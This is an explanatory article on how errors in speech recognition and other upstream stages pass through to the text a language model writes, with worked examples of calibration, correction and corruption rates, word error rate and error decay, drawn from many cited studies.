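# How errors in earlier stages of an AI system reach the fluent text its users read

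## What a multi-stage AI system is and where its errors begin

A multi-stage AI system runs its components in sequence, each working on the result of the one before. Many voice assistants work this way, and so do programs that draft medical notes from recorded consultations, apps that answer questions about a photographed letter, and monitors that turn a heart signal into a written warning. The early components convert sound, an image or a sensor reading into words, labels or numbers. The last component is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing bit by bit. It turns the earlier components' output into the sentences a user reads.

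An upstream component is any stage whose output becomes the input of a later stage. The downstream model is the language model that receives the upstream result and writes the final text. The interface between two components is the form in which one passes its result to the other, such as plain text, a label, or a list with scores. In a cascade, separate components run in sequence, and each has access only to what the previous one passed on. A direct-input model takes in the audio or image itself, with no separate transcription or recognition stage.

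### From sound to sentence

Suppose someone says into a phone, "The boiler went out on Tuesday. The plumber is coming on Thursday at three," and wants a one-line reminder.

The microphone converts vibrations in the air into a varying electrical signal. The phone measures the signal's strength thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Every later stage works only from those numbers, as Kuhn explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026), a review of software that drafts medical notes. If someone points at Thursday on the wall calendar, the system has no record of it.

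Next, a speech recogniser turns the numbers into text. It estimates how well different word sequences fit both the sound and the patterns in the speech it learned from. Several may fit, but it usually passes on only the top hypothesis, the single most likely sequence. Older recognisers, which had separate models for sounds and language, could output a lattice, a network of alternative wordings with scores attached. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, point out that modern systems such as OpenAI's Whisper no longer produce one.

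The transcript also omits how the speaker sounded. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) measures this loss using a model that receives a transcript plus a numerical description of prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Without the prosody, the model answered questions about content almost as well, but its average accuracy on the speaker's emotion, gender, age and accent fell from 64.8% to 38.1%. This loss doesn't matter for a plumbing reminder, but the meaning of "Fine, do what you like" depends on how it is said.

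The language model receives the transcript with an instruction to write a reminder. It predicts a likely next piece of text, appends it, and repeats until the sentence is complete: "The plumber comes on Thursday at three." The reminder leaves out the boiler, which is appropriate because a reminder should be brief. The previous stage had already discarded the other possible wordings of the transcript, and nothing in the reminder shows the reader that there were any.

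*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines how much a direct-input model could gain by avoiding this loss. The "acoustic surplus" is I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), where A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the right answer to the task, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The surplus is near zero for the plumber's day, provided the transcript is right, but it should be large for sarcasm.

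Billa then paired Whisper with the same language models used in three direct-input models and compared the answers item by item. When the direct-input model Ultravox and its matching cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Erasing the text-like information from Ultravox's internal states reduced its accuracy to almost zero, while erasing a random portion of equal size lowered its accuracy on news topics by 4 points. Ultravox therefore seems to contain its own transcription stage. Qwen2-Audio, another direct-input model, agreed with its cascade less often, but it also failed when its text-like information was erased. All the models compared predate 2026, and newer ones may make more use of the sound.

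### Confidence and calibration

A recogniser can attach a confidence score to each word, a numerical estimate that the word is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of cases that turn out right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

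In an invented example, a recogniser gives 200 words a score of 0.9 and 100 words a score of 0.6. It gets 150 of the first group right, an accuracy of 0.75, so it is overconfident by 0.15. It gets 60 of the second group right, so the score matches the accuracy exactly. The expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of words: (200 × 0.15 + 100 × 0) / 300 = 0.10.

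Well-calibrated scores don't necessarily show which words are wrong. The same recogniser got 210 of its 300 words right, so if it gave every word a score of 0.7, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a user find the 90 errors. Whisper has a milder form of this problem. Huo and colleagues set a cut-off on its scores so that the share of bad output accepted equalled the share of good output rejected, and both were about 25% even with little noise.

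A more accurate component does not necessarily have more trustworthy confidence scores. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence was close to its accuracy. If a component passes on only plain text, the downstream model receives no confidence scores at all.

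### Three sources of a false sentence

Suppose the finished reminder reads, "The plumber comes on Tuesday at three," but the speaker said "Thursday". The recogniser may have written "Tuesday", which the language model then copied. This is an inherited error, a false statement in the final text that faithfully repeats or builds on a mistake made upstream. Alternatively, the transcript may have been right and the language model mixed up the two days in it. The wrong day is then a hallucination, content that a model adds without support in its input. It is also possible that both stages made mistakes. If a slamming door drowned out "on Thursday", the transcript might read, "The boiler went out on Tuesday. The plumber is coming at three," and the language model might fill the gap with the only day it had. In that case, the error required both the recogniser's omission and the language model's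 wrong addition.

The reader gets the same seven words each time. Their grammar and tone show no sign of an error, because the language model writes fluently whatever it receives. Checking the transcript would reveal the error in the second and third cases, but not in the first, where the transcript and reminder agree and only the recording differs. Some automatic tests have the same limit by design. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for voice agents, judges the language model in a cascade against the transcript it read, because the model never receives the audio. This avoids penalizing the model for transcription errors, but a reply that builds on a misheard word can then pass as faithful, so the benchmark needs a separate measure to catch mistakes in the transcript.

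*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of note-drafting software in a heart clinic, reports that the drug name pantoprazole came out as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer history. The first error looks like a speech recogniser's mistake and the second like a language model's. The second is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary medical advice.

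People with access to the whole conversation can sort errors by origin, up to a point. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on calls with simulated customers, and two raters labelled the first critical error in each failed call. Text models could complete one group of tasks that most of the voice agents failed even with clean audio. In that group, the raters attributed 13 of the agents' 34 errors to logic, 10 to transcription and 6 to hallucination, such as an agent announcing a new shipping address that it had never entered. In tasks that the agents failed only under noise, accents and interruptions, logic and transcription each accounted for 16 of 43 errors, and hallucination for 6. The raters initially agreed on 76 of 91 calls. Because each call got only one label, these counts don't show how many failures had more than one cause.

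The balance also depends on the task. In Billa's comparison, 81% of the news stories that Ultravox and its cascade both got wrong had a correct transcription, so the fault lay in the reasoning. When the task was to judge whether a film review was favourable, 66% of the shared errors involved a damaged transcript. Losing one "not" can reverse a verdict, and losing one noun can matter as much. The answer to a question about a "mountie" at a subway station was Toronto, but "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante". Without that clue to Canada, both systems chose New York.

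### Why upstream components err

Noise is the most familiar cause. Huo and colleagues mixed speech-like noise into recordings at 29 levels and ran a mid-sized version of Whisper on them. Its word errors climbed quickly once the noise was louder than the speech. Its confidence scores stayed reliable up to somewhat higher noise levels, then failed too. At the worst levels, 10–20% of the word pieces it produced were wrong and still had a score above 0.7. Such scores are therefore unreliable for finding doubtful words in the recordings that most need checking.

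A component also makes errors on input unlike its training examples. Kuhn cites work on home health visits in which speech recognisers transcribed Black patients less accurately than White patients, and expects similar trouble with atypical speech and with accents that are rare in training data. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave their simulated callers a French accent, the cascades' task completion rate fell by an average of 10 points, while none of the three speech-to-speech models, which turn audio directly into audio, lost accuracy significantly. In the retail tasks of *τ-Voice*, however, a mix of accents lowered the score of xAI's voice agent from 48% to 30% and that of Google's from 45% to 44%. Both benchmarks used synthetic voices, so the figures are only a rough guide, but such different declines suggest that much of the difficulty comes from how a developer built and trained the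 system.

More training does not help when the input itself is ambiguous. "Ann" and "Anne" sound the same, so if a caller gives only a first name, even the best possible recogniser can only split its confidence between the two spellings. A plain-text interface then forces it to print one.

Errors can also begin with missing input, which Whisper handles badly. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) ran three OpenAI versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech: 42 of silence, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds. Every version wrote text for every clip. According to the paper, this happens because the part of Whisper that writes the words is a language model guided by the sound. When the sound gives little guidance, the model relies on the language patterns it learned, and it has no output that stands for silence. Other counts are lower, and rates vary widely with the definition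 of a hallucination. An earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that one of the same versions wrote text for 40.3% of non-speech inputs. The fault is not inevitable, since a version with further training on Malay wrote text for only 16.7% of the silent clips.

Direct-input models can do the same. *MECAT* (2025), a test of audio understanding, includes two clips with no discernible speech. The small model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in the first. Several newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly reported no speech in either clip.

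### From language pipelines to compound systems

Such chains are much older than chatbots. Language-processing programs of the 1990s and 2000s typically split a text into words, tagged each word as a noun or verb, worked out the grammar, and then looked for names or answers. Automated telephone lines began with a speech recogniser and ended with a synthetic voice. When GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 as a text-only model, one developer gave it a voice in the same way, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI Realtime API*.

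By then, researchers had shown how hard it is to tell which part of a multi-stage system caused an error. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector picked words from a vocabulary of 1,000 to describe the image and gave each a score. A language model, far simpler than today's, used those words to write 500 candidate captions without access to the image. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and chose one.

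One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the image. The detector had proposed the word with a score of only 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. The researchers could not tell which component was at fault by inspecting the failure, so they tried repairs. They paid crowdworkers to correct the detector's word lists, remove captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and choose the best of the reranker's top ten. They fed each correction back into the running system and had workers rate the new captions for 1,000 images.

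| Repair | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all repairs | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The reranker mattered most, although the system's designers had expected the detector to. This was partly because no later stage could undo the reranker's choice. The reranker also had an advantage in this test, because having people choose the best caption is very close to having people rate captions. But for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten, so reranking could not help.

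Some repairs did not improve the system as a whole, and some harmed it. Correcting the activities lowered the score by 0.7 points, or seven images in a thousand. That drop could be chance, but individual cases show how a repair can do harm. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the mistaken word "computer" from the detector's list. The caption got worse because the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and wrote about a person instead.

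Today's chains often have language models at several stages. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes compound systems that combine language models with search, software tools, checking steps and stored records. In these systems, a weakly supported result at one step can become the basis for later decisions. A system that takes input directly can still have boundaries between stages. OpenAI's rebuilt ChatGPT Voice, which *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* dates to July 2026, uses a model that listens and speaks at the same time, but it passes harder work to a separate reasoning model (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*).

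Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found that repairing one stage of a modern chain can also make the system worse. Their customer-service agent rewrote the request, planned, chose a tool and composed a reply, with a language model at each stage. They replaced one stage's output at a time with a stronger model's answer and found that the tool-choosing stage caused the most failures. Yet adding five worked corrections to that stage's instructions made two of the three agents they tested worse, while doing the same for the request-rewriting stage tended to help. They hypothesize that later stages had adapted to the tool-choosing stage's usual errors. The repair tests covered a single retail setting. When Yoon and Kim supplied the correct tool choice outright in two of the three agents, both improved sharply. One of those two had got worse with the worked corrections, so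 in that agent the tool-choosing stage was a real bottleneck and the harm came from the repair method.

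## How an error passes, grows or disappears between stages

### Multiplying accuracies

The simplest way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. Suppose a speech recogniser and a stage that looks up the customer's record each get 95% of requests right, and the language model gets 98% right. The chain's accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.88, so roughly 12 requests in 100 go wrong even though no single stage fails on more than 5.

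This product rule is exact if the stages' errors are independent and the final answer is right only when every stage is right. Real chains often break both conditions.

Errors tend to cluster on the same inputs. A mumbled request with an unusual surname is hard for the recogniser and hard to look up. If all the errors in the example fell on the same requests, the chain would be 95% accurate, the same as its weakest stage. If no two errors fell on the same request, the failures would add up to 12% and the chain would be 88% accurate. The product rule therefore gives nearly the worst case here, provided the developer measured each accuracy inside the running chain. Developers often test a stage on clean input instead. The stage may do much worse on the garbled input it gets in use, and the product would then overstate the chain's accuracy.

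*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates "primary" errors, which a stage makes by itself, from "propagated" errors, which bad input triggers. The two kinds are hard to tell apart afterwards because an error log doesn't show which kind an error is, and an upstream error only raises the risk of a later one.

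The second condition fails because many upstream errors don't matter to the task. A news story's topic, for example, is usually still clear when a few words are lost. Billa connected a large and a small version of Whisper to the same language model. The small version transcribed considerably worse, but both cascades classified 85.0% of news stories correctly, and on film reviews they scored 88.5% and 87.8%.

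Other tasks depend on a few particular words. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) tested a system that finds an object in aerial or satellite imagery from a spoken description. The system needs the words for spatial relations to pick out the right object. With an older speech recogniser that garbled or dropped these words, it succeeded in 53.0% of cases. With a newer one that kept them, it succeeded in 80.8%, compared with 81.0% when given perfect text.

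### Correction and corruption

A later stage can also correct an error or make a correct input wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, describes this with two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong inputs that a stage corrects. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of correct inputs that it makes wrong. The success rate is p0 before the stage and p1 after it.

The results that are right afterwards come from two groups: those that were right and stayed right, p0(1 − γ), and those that were wrong and got corrected, (1 − p0)c. Hence

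p1 = p0(1 − γ) + (1 − p0)c,

and subtracting p0 from both sides gives

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ.

This identity follows from counting alone, so it holds for any set of cases scored before and after a stage. Liu and Meng derived it independently in 2026.

A stage with c = 0.5 and γ = 0.04 fixes half of its wrong inputs and breaks 4% of its right ones. If 750 of 1,000 inputs are right, it fixes 125 and breaks 30, so accuracy rises from 75% to 84.5%. If 950 are right, it fixes 25 and breaks 38, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.7%. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the stage has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. The same base-rate effect makes most positive results false when a decent medical test is used to screen for a rare disease.

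The break-even point is p0 = c/(c + γ), which is about 92.6% here. When 95% of inputs are right, they outnumber the wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a stage that corrupts more than one right input in 19 does net harm even if it fixes every error. The more accurate the upstream component is, the less room any added checking step has to help, including a language model that rewrites transcripts.

Whether revision helps a model can depend strongly on how many of its answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models reconsider their own answers without new evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, working on arithmetic problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger model only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model's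 accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the larger model's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17% accuracy and the larger one, at 89%, had few wrong answers to correct. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang examined.

The correction rate may also fall as the earlier stage improves. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. More of DeepSeek's errors were in its logic or in how it set up the problem, which a second look rarely fixes. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, based on a few models.

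Reitich also measured what happens when one model's work becomes another's input. Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved each problem again after seeing the other model's worked solution.

| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solution | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right when working alone | 419 (83.8%) | 173 (34.6%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
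| Right answers corrupted | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Right afterwards | 337 (67.4%) | 426 (85.2%) |

Llama lost more than a quarter of its right answers after reading a weaker model's work. Mistral's large gain took it to about the level Llama had reached alone, so much of that gain may come from copying Llama's answers. The prompt didn't ask either model to check the solution it was given, and a prompt that did might produce different rates.

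Correction and corruption rates depend on the particular set-up, and small changes to the interface can alter them. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, but it broke 100 when the prompt also included material written by Mistral. In another test, Qwen 2.5 chose among four candidate answers to each of 200 maths problems. It picked the original answer 79% of the time when that answer came first, and 28% when the order was shuffled. Shuffling raised the estimated corruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4% and the correction rate from 25.5% to 34.9%.

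The rates also depend on the mix of cases. Reitich used the rates from one sample of arithmetic problems to predict Mistral's accuracy on another. With the same mix of simple and complex problems, the prediction was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new sample contained problems of only one level of complexity, it was off by 7.1 points. Measuring separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. A developer who measures a stage on clear recordings therefore can't assume that the same rates apply to noisy ones.

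Rates measured separately at each stage can be combined to predict the whole chain's accuracy only if each stage's results depend on whether the answer it receives is right or wrong, and not on how that answer arose. Reitich tested this assumption by adding a checking step, run by Qwen 2.5, after Mistral had received Llama's solution. Rates pooled across all problem types overestimated the final accuracy by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type cut those errors to 2 and 6 points.

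### Repairing one stage

Rearranging the identity shows when a better upstream component helps:

p1 = c + (1 − c − γ)p0.

With a correction rate of c = 0.5 and a corruption rate of γ = 0.04, each point of accuracy gained upstream adds 0.46 points to final accuracy. If the two rates stay fixed and add up to less than 1, an upstream improvement can't lower final accuracy, so a repair that does lower it must have changed how later stages behave. Suppose a repair raises upstream accuracy from 75% to 80%, but the next stage's corruption rate rises from 4% to 12%. Final accuracy then falls from 84.5% to 80.4%.

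Suppose a speech recogniser usually writes "fifty" when callers on a poor phone line say "fifteen", so the developer instructs the language model to read "fifty" as "fifteen". If someone later improves the recogniser, most of the fifties in the transcript will be correct, but the language model will still read them as "fifteen".

Yoon and Kim suspect that a less deliberate version of this, which they call a "linguistic contract", explains why worked corrections harmed their customer-service agents. They scored each run with a failure index, where higher is worse, and it averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action was right and 4.69 when it was wrong.

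In the agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model's answer lowered the index by 1.02 when it replaced the tool choice, 0.82 for the plan, 0.59 for the reply and 0.36 for the rewritten request. The worked corrections had a very different pattern of effects:

| Agent's model | Corrections at the tool-choosing stage | Corrections at the request-rewriting stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
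| Qwen3-32b | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

The difference between the two places was statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32b. No single improvement at the request-rewriting stage was significant after Yoon and Kim corrected for multiple comparisons.

To test their explanation, they gave the tool-choosing stage cleaner input and measured the share of tasks in which rerunning it reduced failures. The share was 98.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 96.0% for Qwen3-32b and zero for Llama 4 Scout, the only agent that the corrections didn't harm. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only three agents. The test is also indirect, because it measures how much the tool-choosing stage gains from cleaner input, not whether later stages had adapted to its mistakes.

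The corrections given to Qwen3-32b came from GPT-4o-mini's failures, so a poor fit may also explain the largest harm. In the GPT-4o-mini agent, rewriting the tool-choosing stage's instructions or upgrading its model made almost no difference. The result is therefore a good reason to rerun the whole chain after each repair, but it gives little reason to leave a faulty component alone. In the satellite-image system, a better recogniser removed almost the entire loss.

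### What a later stage cannot recover

There is a limit to how much a later stage can repair. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines mutual information, the measure I in Billa's formula for the acoustic surplus, as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), the uncertainty about X minus what remains of it once Y is known. Suppose that X influences Y, Y influences Z, and Z depends on X only through Y. The data-processing inequality then states that

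I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In a cascade that transcribes speech and then replies to the transcript, the reply can't contain more information about what the speaker said than the transcript does.

Someone who has both the transcript (Y) and the reply (Z) knows no more about the speech (X) than someone who has only the transcript, because the reply was made without access to the recording. So I(X;(Y,Z)) = I(X;Y). Taking the transcript away can't add information, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;(Y,Z)), and therefore at most I(X;Y).

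Language models often correct transcripts, but general knowledge can improve their guesses without restoring what a transcript has lost. Suppose a slamming door hides the day in 100 recordings, and the recogniser writes "Tuesday" in all of them. 70 of the callers said "Thursday" and 30 said "Tuesday", and the transcripts are otherwise identical. A language model that copies the transcript gets 30 right. One that has learned that this plumber mostly works on Thursdays can write "Thursday" every time and get 70 right, but it then introduces an error into the 30 transcripts that were correct. No rule can be expected to get more than 70 right, because nothing in the transcripts separates the two groups of callers.

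If a caller had added "the day after Wednesday", the model could have worked out the right day for that recording, because the transcript would have kept the information in another form. Lost information also doesn't always matter. Tulsiani gives the example of working out which of two biased coins someone tossed, where the number of heads is as informative as the full sequence of tosses. Similarly, a transcript can be as useful as the recording for identifying a news story's topic.

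When the missing information does matter, a better language model should make little difference, and experiments fit that prediction. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared decisions based on a recording with decisions based on a written transcript, in 206 test conditions where the speaker's voice carried a cue that should change the system's decision. The average shift was 0.01 in a cascade of Whisper and the language model gpt-oss-120b, 0.02 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.03 with Claude Sonnet 5, none of them clearly different from zero. Adding labels for emotion and background sounds to the transcript produced a shift of 0.06, only just distinguishable from zero. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, similarly found that transcription errors reduced the performance of strong and weak language models by about the same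 proportion.

The inequality also applies inside a direct-input model, where an encoder turns sound into internal numbers before the language model works on them. *EvA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that further training of the language model can't restore what the encoder has discarded. Many such models use Whisper's encoder, which was built for words and can lose other sounds. Xie and colleagues added a second encoder for non-speech sounds to the model Kimi-Audio. On one benchmark, its score rose from 66.2% to 77.6% for recognising what was in the audio and from 59.6% to 64.2% for reasoning about it. On two other benchmarks, the recognition score rose by only 2 to 3 points. The new version also had extra training, so these gains can't all be attributed to the second encoder.

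### Keeping more than one hypothesis

A recogniser often has more information than it passes on. Suppose a plumber leaves a muffled voicemail and the user asks, "Do I need to be home at three?" The recogniser considers three wordings:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Answer it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't come at three" | 0.40 | X: no |
| "I can come at three" | 0.35 | Y: yes |
| "I'll come at three" | 0.25 | Y: yes |

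A cascade that passes on only the top hypothesis answers "no". But "yes" is the more likely answer, because the other two wordings both mean "yes" and have a combined probability of 0.60.

Averaging over the hypotheses avoids this. If x is the recording, z a possible transcript and y an answer, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|z)P(z|x),

where the sum runs over all the transcripts. For "yes", this gives 0 × 0.40 + 1 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.60. The formula also works when a transcript leaves the answer uncertain. If each wording supported its answer with a probability of only 0.9, "yes" would get 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.58.

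When each transcript implies a single answer, averaging can change the result only if the top transcript has a probability of 0.5 or less. Averaging also depends on the recogniser being well calibrated. If it were overconfident and gave "can't" a probability of 0.55, the average would favour "no", just as the top transcript does.

In a longer chain the sum soon becomes unmanageable, since three stages with ten possible outputs each already allow 1,000 paths. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) is an early description of a practical method for programs that analysed language in several steps. It treated the chain as a network of linked probabilities and approximated the sum by sampling. Such a method picks one output at random at each stage, according to its probability, and passes it to the next. After many runs, the most frequent final answer is the estimate.

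In the voicemail example, five runs would produce a majority for "yes" only 68% of the time, while 101 runs would do so about 98% of the time. Each run repeats all the later stages, which takes a lot of computation when one of them is a large language model. With three hypotheses, it takes less computation to process each one once and weight the results.

### Errors that fade with time

So far, each example has followed a single input through the chain once. A self-driving car processes a continuous stream, so an upstream error can lose its influence as new data arrive. Pan and colleagues built a model of this for the part of a car's software that detects objects and then works out where they are. The rate of errors at a later stage at time t is

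λ(t) = λ0 + Σ α exp(−β(t − tj)).

The constant λ0 is the stage's rate of primary errors. Each upstream error, at time tj, immediately adds α to the rate, and this addition then shrinks at a speed set by β. If several components feed the stage, each has its own α and β. If, for example, α and β are both 0.3 per second, the effect of one upstream error halves every 2.3 seconds and is down to 5% after ten. That error causes one extra downstream error in total, on average.

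Pan and colleagues tested the model in a driving simulator. They injected errors into the camera- and laser-based object detectors at rates meant to mimic snow, rain and fog. They used the first 180 seconds of each run to predict the number of errors in the last 20. When the bad weather came and went, their model predicted much better than standard reliability models, which ignore propagation. When conditions stayed the same, the models did about equally well.

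Pan and colleagues assume that an earlier error's influence decays exponentially. They justify this by noting that a car acts mainly on its latest data, which correct or override earlier errors. Their comparison supports including propagation in the model, but it doesn't show that the decay is exponential, because none of the rival models had a different form of decay.

The reasoning also doesn't carry over to many chains that end in written text. A camera gets another view of the same pedestrian a fraction of a second later, but a speech recogniser usually processes a voicemail only once. If it wrongly writes "Tuesday" and the system saves the transcript, every later summary or reply that draws on it starts from the same mistake. In the model's terms, β stays near zero until someone corrects the transcript.

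## Speech: from a misheard word to a wrong answer

A speech recogniser first cuts the sound into short, overlapping slices called frames. Soniox's *How speech-to-text works* describes a design in which each frame lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10, so a second of speech gives about 100 frames. For each frame, the recogniser estimates how likely each possible sound or letter is.

A speech recogniser that takes the likeliest symbol in each frame of audio can miss the right word, because that word may contain a symbol that is not the likeliest in any frame. Many recognisers therefore keep several candidate strings and choose between them only at the end. A recogniser that transcribes live has to output words before the sentence is over, although it can sometimes correct them afterwards.

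*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) reports that Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" when there was background noise, and that the language model then chose the wrong object and the wrong action. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the recogniser gave "Feet down" a probability of 0.48 and "Heat down" 0.45. If it passed on only "Feet down", the language model would receive no sign that the two were nearly tied.

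### Word error rate

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate. It compares the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). If the speaker said N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

"Feet down" has a word error rate of 50%, because one word out of two is wrong. "The plumber is coming on Thursday at three" has eight words. If the recogniser writes "A plumber" instead of "The plumber", the rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. Writing "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday" gives the same rate, but the user stays at home on the wrong day.

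The word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can write more words than the speaker said. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a legal recording, where a recogniser transcribed "it can't be done" as "I'm going to start with the first one." The paper's scoring software expands contractions, so it counts five spoken words and nine transcribed ones. None match, so there are five substitutions and four insertions. Nine errors divided by five spoken words gives a rate of 180%.

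Word error rate doesn't measure how misleading a transcript is. One recogniser turned the test phrase "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which is visibly garbled and has an error rate of 75%. Another turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", which has an error rate of 100% but looks like something a person might have said. Atwany and colleagues tested 20 recognisers and warn that a low word error rate can also hide invented text. In a 1,000-word transcript, an invented sentence of ten words adds only one percentage point.

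In *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models*, Pulikodan, K and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the consequences of errors more directly. One language model wrote as many questions as it could about a correct transcript. A second model answered each question twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the recogniser's version. A third judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. The "answer error rate" is the share of questions whose two answers differed in meaning.

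| Recogniser | Recordings | Word error rate | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 large | Audiobooks | 2.76% | 26.43% |
| Whisper tiny | Audiobooks | 8.72% | 30.09% |
| wav2vec2 large | Read sentences | 17.84% | 23.01% |
| Whisper large | Political speech | 18.96% | 43.45% |
| Whisper medium | Political speech | 36.63% | 47.39% |

On audiobooks, wav2vec2 got fewer than three words in 100 wrong, yet more than a quarter of the answers changed. It made over six times as many word errors on the read sentences, but slightly fewer answers changed. Pulikodan and colleagues suggest that recognisers tend to miss less common words, which language models often can't restore. A single wrong name can also affect several questions about the same sentence.

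However, the answer error rate probably overstates the damage. Pulikodan and colleagues report no control in which the model answered the same questions twice from the correct transcript. Two such runs might well produce different answers, and the judging model can make mistakes too. This could help explain why the answer error rate for audiobooks stays above 25% even with the most accurate recognisers. The weak link between the two measures is harder to dismiss, and it fits earlier work. According to *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026), different measures may rank the same recognisers differently.

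### 1,500 Korean questions

Jung and Choi avoided part of this problem by using questions with known answers. They took the questions from a Korean reading test that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. After removing questions with digits or special characters, they selected 1,500 and had a synthetic voice read them aloud. They added background noise at seven levels, transcribed the recordings with the large version of Whisper, and gave each transcript and its passage to four language models. The passage was always correct, so only the question could contain transcription errors.

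The noise levels ran from +20 to −10 decibels in steps of five. At +20 the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at zero they are equal, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Jung and Choi counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, because it can be unclear where one Korean word ends and the next begins. The share of wrong characters was 3.5% at +20 decibels, 6.9% at +5 and 49.8% at −10.

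They scored the answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer. The table shows the F1 scores, each followed in brackets by its percentage of the same model's score on correctly typed questions.

| Language model | Typed question | +20 dB | +5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.811 (99%) | 0.795 (97%) | 0.518 (63%) |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.654 (99%) | 0.636 (96%) | 0.469 (71%) |
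| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.839 (99%) | 0.824 (97%) | 0.580 (68%) |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.865 (99%) | 0.839 (96%) | 0.586 (67%) |

Jung and Choi summarise this as about 99%, 96% and 67% of the baseline. They conclude that the main bottleneck is information lost in transcription, not the language model's ability. The results support this reasonably well. Under the heaviest noise, the best model on typed questions, EXAONE, kept 67% of its score, while the weakest, SOLAR, kept 71%. The stronger models still gave better answers at every noise level, so choosing a better language model is worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably make the system less sensitive to noise.

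The correct passage probably helped the models keep two thirds of their score when half the characters were wrong. A model that can read only part of a question can still look for a likely answer in a short text. A system that gets all its input from the recogniser, such as one that summarises meetings, has no correct text to rely on.

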